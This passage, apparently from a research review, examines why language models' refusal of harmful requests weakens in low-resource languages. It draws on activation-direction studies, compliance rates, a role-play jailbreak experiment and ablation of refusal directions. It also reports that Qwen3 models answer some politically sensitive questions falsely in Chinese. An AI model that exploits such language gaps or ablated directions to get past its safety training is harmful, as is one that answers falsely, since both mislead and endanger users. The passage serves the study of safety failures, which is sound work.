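One explanation for unsafe answers outside English is poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured with a silhouette score. This score compares how tightly each group clusters with how far apart the groups are, and higher values mean cleaner separation. English scored highest in all three models compared. But in Llama, Yoruba scored higher (0.32) than German (0.22), even though Llama was much less safe in Yoruba and complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German. The score therefore can't explain the difference in safety between the two languages.

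The silhouette score and the AUC also measure different things. Two groups can overlap in most of an activation's thousands of dimensions, which lowers the silhouette score, and still be almost perfectly separated along one direction, which gives a high AUC. Separation can therefore look poor in one study and good in the other.

Ivanova tested the claim of universality in three more languages with Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Strengthening the English direction lowered these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%. The Belarusian direction had a strong effect in English and Tajik and a weak one in Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not work reliably in any language, including their own.

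To see this, she had to allow for how few refusals there were to lose. Removing a direction can raise compliance in Tajik by at most eight points, from 92% to 100%, so she calculated:

effect = (compliance after removal − compliance before) ÷ (100% − compliance before)

Removing the English direction eliminated most of the model's few refusals in Tajik (an effect of about 0.89), while removing the Tajik direction had no effect. The model's Tajik refusals therefore seem to depend on the same direction as its English ones, but researchers can't find that direction from Tajik requests, perhaps because the model refuses so few of them.

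The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues limited their claim to languages in which models refuse reliably, and Ivanova confirms that the English direction has some effect outside that group. But her results rule out the stronger claim that the direction can be derived from any language. They come from a single model and machine-translated requests. She checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, not of the three languages she tested.

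Examining only one layer may also exaggerate the differences between languages. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, but the two were most similar at later layers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared three models in eight languages and found that signals about harm were concentrated in late layers, though their order differed between models.

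*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, which covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, presents a sharper conflict. It measures the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the English direction, then calculates how much of the English gap remains in each language. If harmful requests score 10 points above harmless ones in English and 1 point above them in Hausa, Hausa retains 10%. Less than 10% remained in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language in the paper's main results. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which retained 27%.

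A small gap can occur with a high AUC if scores vary little within each group. But in six of the 12 combinations the gap was slightly negative, meaning harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. These include Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5, for which Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above chance at almost the same layer.

The two studies used different requests, and one took its direction from English alone while the other pooled ten languages. Native speakers corrected the translations in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, so bad translation probably doesn't explain its weaker signals. If its harmful and harmless requests were also more alike in style than those in the other study, the other study's high AUCs may partly reflect style. Scoring one set of matched requests along both directions could settle this.

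### The assistant direction in 31 languages

The weakening might not be specific to harm. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied a direction that separates a model's ordinary behaviour as an assistant from its behaviour when playing other characters. They put 50 everyday questions to Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages, first with no special instructions and then with the model playing 30 roles, including a doctor, a soldier and a genie. The assistant direction runs from the model's average activation in these roles to its average without a role.

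The direction between a language's assistant and role-playing averages had a cosine similarity to the English direction that ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate calculations of the English direction had a similarity of 0.969, and two of the Swahili direction had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation can't account for most of this range. Similarity to English had a correlation of 0.774 with a language's share of Common Crawl, and the distance between the two averages had a correlation of 0.904 with that share. Both correlations were weaker in Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.482 and 0.529.

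Yoo and colleagues also tested two of the rival predictors from the regression on unsafe answers: tokenizer fertility, measured in tokens per character rather than per word, and how much a language's basic vocabulary differs from English. With share and fertility in the same regression, share still predicted the size of the direction (coefficient 0.758), and fertility did not (p = 0.544). Both predicted the direction's similarity to English about equally strongly, with coefficients of 0.485 for share and −0.429 for fertility. In a separate regression that controlled for vocabulary difference, share remained a predictor, while vocabulary difference had no clear effect.

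These results make it less likely that tokenization explains the whole pattern, but they describe the geometry of a direction, not the rate of unsafe answers. To connect the two, the researchers combined MultiJail requests with a role-play jailbreak in nine languages. Pushing activations towards the assistant side cut the rate of clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%. Using each language's own direction instead of the English one changed the rate by at most a few points. Even large differences between the languages' directions may therefore have little effect on safety.

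Chinese did not fit the pattern. It has one of the largest web shares, but its similarity to English was only 0.621, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its direction was also the largest of the 31. Qwen probably trained on more Chinese text than the web share implies, which might explain the direction's size but not its low similarity to English.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant persona is partly one of rule-following, because Qwen3 models refuse to answer or answer falsely on some politically sensitive subjects in Chinese. If this guess is right, the content of the training matters as well as the amount. Under the jailbreak, Chinese was also the only one of the nine languages in which the unmodified model gave no answers with the highest harmfulness rating. A model can evidently be safe in a language whose assistant direction is not close to the English one.

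### Missing safety data or thin pretraining

A weak refusal signal is compatible with mismatched generalization, but it changes the explanation of why the model fails to refuse. The model's ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests and its refusal mechanism both carry over to rare languages at least in part, but the signal connecting them is weaker in those languages.

If the signal is weak because safety training included too few Swahili examples, this refines mismatched generalization by showing where the missing coverage has its effect. The weak signal is a rival explanation if the cause is instead too little Swahili in pretraining, which might make every distinction the model makes in Swahili fainter, including the one between harmful and harmless. Shen and colleagues made a similar argument about the pretraining of Llama 2.

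The assistant direction gives some support to the second explanation, because it also shrinks as web share falls and isn't specifically about harm. The link that Li and colleagues found between sentence matching and the transfer of English safety training also gives this explanation some support. But Yoo and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training without access to Qwen's data.

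The success of recalibration also doesn't show why the score is too low, since thirty-two examples can correct it whatever the cause. The activation evidence supports weak triggering as a description of many failures in small open models, but doesn't establish what causes the weak triggering.

A more informative test would measure the same scores in a model before and after safety training, as Zhao and colleagues propose for studying how safety mechanisms form. A pretrained model rarely refuses, but researchers can still measure how far apart it places harmful and harmless requests. If that gap is much smaller in Swahili than in English before safety training, pretraining is at least part of the cause. If the gaps are similar until safety training, missing safety data is the better explanation.
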